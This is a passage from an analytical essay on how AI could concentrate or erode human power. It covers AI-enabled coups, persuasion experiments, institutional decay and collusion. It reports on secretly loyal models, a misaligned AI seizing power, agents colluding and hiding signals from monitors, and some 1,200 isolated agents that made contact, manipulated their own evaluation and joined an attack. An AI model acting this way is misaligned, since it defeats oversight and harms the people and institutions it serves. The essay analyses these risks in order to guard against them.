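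Growth could reverse this result. If AI made the economy ten times larger, providing people with the same standard of living would take only 2 per cent of output, and even a selfish ruler would do better to pay for it. But the land, food and energy people need could become much more expensive if AI companies bid for the same land and electricity.

### Would everyone lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that most people could lose their influence but doubts that everyone would. If nobody earned wages, all income would go to the human owners of capital. If AI systems earned money, governments could tax more than half of it. A small group of owners, executives and officials would therefore probably hold nearly all the power. Aligned AI assistants would truthfully warn this group if it was about to lose control too, and the group would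 be small enough to reach an agreement. The notes estimate that, if people solve alignment, the disempowerment of everyone is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

This is a good reply to the claim that all humans would lose power, but people outside the small group would still lose it. The notes also give a more convincing case for the original claim. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. Many customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term dangers, so companies supply them. People who insist on truthful AI become a shrinking minority. A flattering assistant might be aligned with the company that sells it while working against the interests of the person who uses it.

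Another reply is that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes this point while proposing a kind of human-owned company through which AI agents could hold assets. People will keep these powers on paper, but officials still have to count the votes and carry out the result. Kulveit and colleagues worry that leaders will find elections easier to ignore once those leaders no longer need voters for anything else.

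In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out how people would fight back. Movements form, opponents organise against them, and governments change course. People also react to what they expect, as when customers who believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička therefore thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

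This makes a smooth, unopposed decline less plausible. But opposition also needs leverage, and a general strike is most effective while employers need workers. The notes suggest that people can deal with gradual disempowerment as it emerges, because it is slow and they will understand it better later. Relying on this is risky if people become less able to respond in the meantime.

Some people question whether the loss would be bad. In the discussion of Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* post (2025), Matthew Barnett observed that the aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution and that most people don't think this was bad. However, former aristocrats lived among people who still needed one another's work. They could take a job or join a political party, whereas people replaced by AI might have much less to offer.

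### Command without refusal

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a much faster way for a few people to gain control. At present even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going. AI that surpassed human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons design and hacking could change this in three ways:

- **Open loyalty.** An army might buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. The robots might then obey an illegal order.
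- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could replace the staff with obedient AI and order it to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation would do the same to its successors, and some of these might eventually control weapons.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or hack an army's robots.

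If an illegal order needs the cooperation of 20 officers, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is about 12 per cent. If 20 copies of one AI model replace them, the copies will probably all make the same choice. The model would be a better safeguard than the officers if it reliably refused illegal orders, but it would remove the safeguard if it reliably obeyed them. Whoever decides what the model does when a leader and the law conflict therefore gains much of the officers' power to block illegal orders.

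Even aligned AI needs some way to choose whom to obey when a president orders something and a court forbids it. Forethought warns that developers could align AI with one person instead of society as a whole, and that such AI would be especially useful in a coup.

The question "aligned to whom?" may also distract from a more urgent danger. In *Aligned to whom?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the question moot because nobody can yet give an AI any particular goals. They fear that debating it makes superintelligence look like a prize and so encourages countries to race to build it. If people ever learn to aim a superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares would suggest the "coherent extrapolated volition" of all living humans. The AI would look for goals people would agree on if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be.

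Their advice makes sense if the first superintelligence would escape everyone's control. But a coup might need only AI that can replace soldiers and officials, which developers may be able to direct much sooner. The two dangers can also reinforce each other. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that people attempting such a coup must trust their AI and can't easily use other people to control it, so a misaligned system could seize power for itself.

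Forethought wants developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, to audit models and their training data for secret loyalties, and to share new capabilities with several independent groups. Computer security should be strong enough to stop even a company's senior executives from tampering with a model. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. They should also avoid merging AI development into a single project unless other risks require it. This last recommendation conflicts with some proposals for enforcing a pause.

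Buying an army's robots from several suppliers may not be enough to prevent a coup. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If four companies each supplied a quarter of the robots, someone who controlled one quarter might still succeed. The audits also need a legislature that can demand them and experts who can carry them out. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but thinks that some, such as restrictions built into the technology, would be hard for one person to remove.

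### How persuasive is AI?

Leaders who still need people's consent could use AI to try to persuade them, and there is now good experimental evidence on how well AI does this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June, reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

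| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Their average shift rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant and the AI still led by about 4 points.

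The AI's main advantage seems to be how much information it can supply. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly couldn't tell when their partner gave them false information.

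In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

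The experiments measured single conversations between strangers who were paid to take part. An official who reads an AI's advice can ask colleagues, consult documents and wait a week before deciding. But that official may also consult the same AI every day, and the experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated persuasion add up. If the lasting effects did simply add up, seven conversations about one policy would leave a shift as large as the immediate effect of one conversation.

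An AI that is well aligned with its user wouldn't protect the other people it talks to. A lobbyist's AI can faithfully follow instructions to persuade a legislator. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that AI companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models can be used to argue for, even if everyone has equal access. But cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer opponents, and accurate AI could leave people better informed.

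### Expertise and human ties

*How AI Destroys Institutions*, by the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025), argues more broadly that the rule of law, universities and the press survive because people inside them can question decisions, take responsibility and adapt the rules while keeping the public's trust. In their view, AI erodes these abilities in several ways. Staff lose expertise when they hand over the work that builds it. Automated answers cut short the deliberation that makes a decision legitimate. AI also replaces conversations between colleagues, or between citizens and officials, through which people learn to cooperate. Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, explains that they blame the design of AI systems more than misuse.

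Suppose a benefits office uses AI to write all its initial decisions on claims. The decisions are accurate, so managers stop hiring trainees. Ten years later the experienced staff have retired, and nobody in the office can judge whether the AI has applied a new law correctly. Not hiring trainees was sensible in each year, but over time it left the office dependent on a system it couldn't check.

Hartzog and Silbey's essay explains how institutions could decay, but unlike Hackenburg's team, they did not run an experiment. They don't measure how often this decay happens or compare similar institutions with and without AI. Jotwell's review of the essay notes that public trust in institutions has been falling for years, so an institution that declines after adopting AI may have been declining anyway. Hartzog and Silbey's prediction that AI destroys institutions is also much stronger than the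 evidence supports. The messaging service PROMPTS, for example, introduced AI and kept its human experts.

Institutions could test the claim about expertise. A ministry could introduce AI in randomly chosen offices a few years before the rest, then ask staff in both groups to decide the same difficult cases without AI. If those who had used AI did much worse, the ministry would know it needed to reserve some work for people.

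### Collusion

The coordination tools described earlier could also help companies fix prices or officials plan a coup. AI lets a smaller group do the work, which leaves fewer people who might expose it.

AI agents can collude without anyone intending it. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites simulated markets in which AI agents divided up products or reduced competition without being told to. Each agent was pursuing the goal it had been given, so an audit of one agent alone might find nothing wrong.

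A standard model from economics shows why profit-seeking agents would collude. Two firms with no costs sell the same product, and its price is 100 minus the total quantity they sell. If they compete, each sells about 33 units at a price of 33 and earns about 1,111. If they collude and each sells only 25, customers pay 50 per unit, about 50% more, and each firm earns 1,250, about 139 more.

Pierucci and colleagues propose public rules that define what each agent may do, what monitors can observe, and what the penalties are for breaking the rules. In their example, if monitors detected collusion half the time, a fine of more than about 278 would make it unprofitable. This could work well where monitors can recognise collusion, but agents may be able to hide signals to each other in ordinary prices or product descriptions.

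To reduce the danger of collusion, Forethought suggests favouring coordination tools that are more useful when they are open and have many members. A tool that works best when thousands of people can see and join an agreement should be less useful to a small group trying to collude. This is a sensible rule for deciding what to fund, but there are exceptions for both openness and broad membership.

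Firms that fix prices can also benefit from broad membership. With three firms in the market above, each earns 625 if they all compete. If two collude and the third doesn't, the two earn only about 556 each. If all three collude, each earns about 833. Broad membership therefore protects the public only if the members include the people who would pay the higher price.

Openness can also help the people it is meant to restrain. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete makers charged, to encourage competition. Prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year. The economists Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard studied the case and thought the published prices had made it easier for the firms to avoid undercutting each other. Openness is a much better safeguard when it exposes a plan to people who can stop it, as when voters or a court learn that officials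 are preparing a coup.

Developers can't fully control the use of these tools either. A group with its own copy of a capable model could build a private negotiator even if every public product were open. Forethought's rule works better for tools that depend on something shared that plotters can't easily copy, such as a public register or a court's willingness to enforce agreements. Some honest users, including diplomats and whistleblowers, also need secrecy.

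### Institutions made up of AI agents

As organisations delegate more work, AI agents will increasingly cooperate with each other. The July attack on Hugging Face shows that they can already coordinate. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up tasks, developed shared conventions and organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 took part in the attack.

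These agents were not doing what OpenAI intended, so the incident shows that agents can cooperate very effectively toward the wrong goal, but not what aligned agents would do. Törnberg argues that even a well-intentioned group can cooperate successfully and still reach unreliable conclusions. Like reviewers copied from one model, the agents may make the same mistakes, and frequent communication can lead them to agree before anyone has explored the alternatives.

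Törnberg proposes seven principles for such institutions and applies them to scientific research by AI. For example, people who operate research agents would earn credits when their agents wrote adequate reviews and spend them to submit new papers. Reviewers would come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and would record their judgements before seeing anyone else's. Agents could choose their methods, but people would set the goals, decide which risks were acceptable, and answer to everyone affected.

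Each rule could backfire. Credits might encourage superficial reviews or deals between reviewers, so Törnberg suggests reviewing the reviews. He describes MoltJournal, a journal for AI researchers that uses five of the principles. He also wants researchers to place identical groups of agents under different rules and compare the results. This would be a good way to find out what works, but so far the principles are proposals that draw mostly on research about people.

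### When AI would strengthen institutions more than it weakens them

The order of events probably matters a great deal. Norway was an established democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one, unlike many states that became rich from oil before they had strong courts and parliaments. If countries settle who controls military AI and who shares the profits from AI while they still need their citizens' work, those arrangements may last. Norway is an easier case than AI, though, because most Norwegians kept jobs outside the oil industry and the government still depended on them.

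A president with much better AI than the legislature becomes harder to supervise, even if the AI never breaks a law, just as an AI company is harder to supervise when it is better equipped than its regulator. If courts, opposition parties, journalists and ordinary citizens have comparable systems, they can examine more decisions than they can now. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. That would help people notice when leaders were neglecting them, but they would still need elections or courts that could make leaders respond.

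Finally, institutions need enough people who can refuse an order, check an answer or do the work without AI. Keeping them costs money and slows decisions, so institutions that face competition are under more pressure to replace them. A benefits office can keep staff who overrule its AI because it has no faster rival to lose to. A company that keeps such staff may lose customers to one that doesn't, unless the law requires both to keep them. An army most needs people who can refuse an illegal order, but it also has the strongest reason to replace them if it expects its enemies to do so first.
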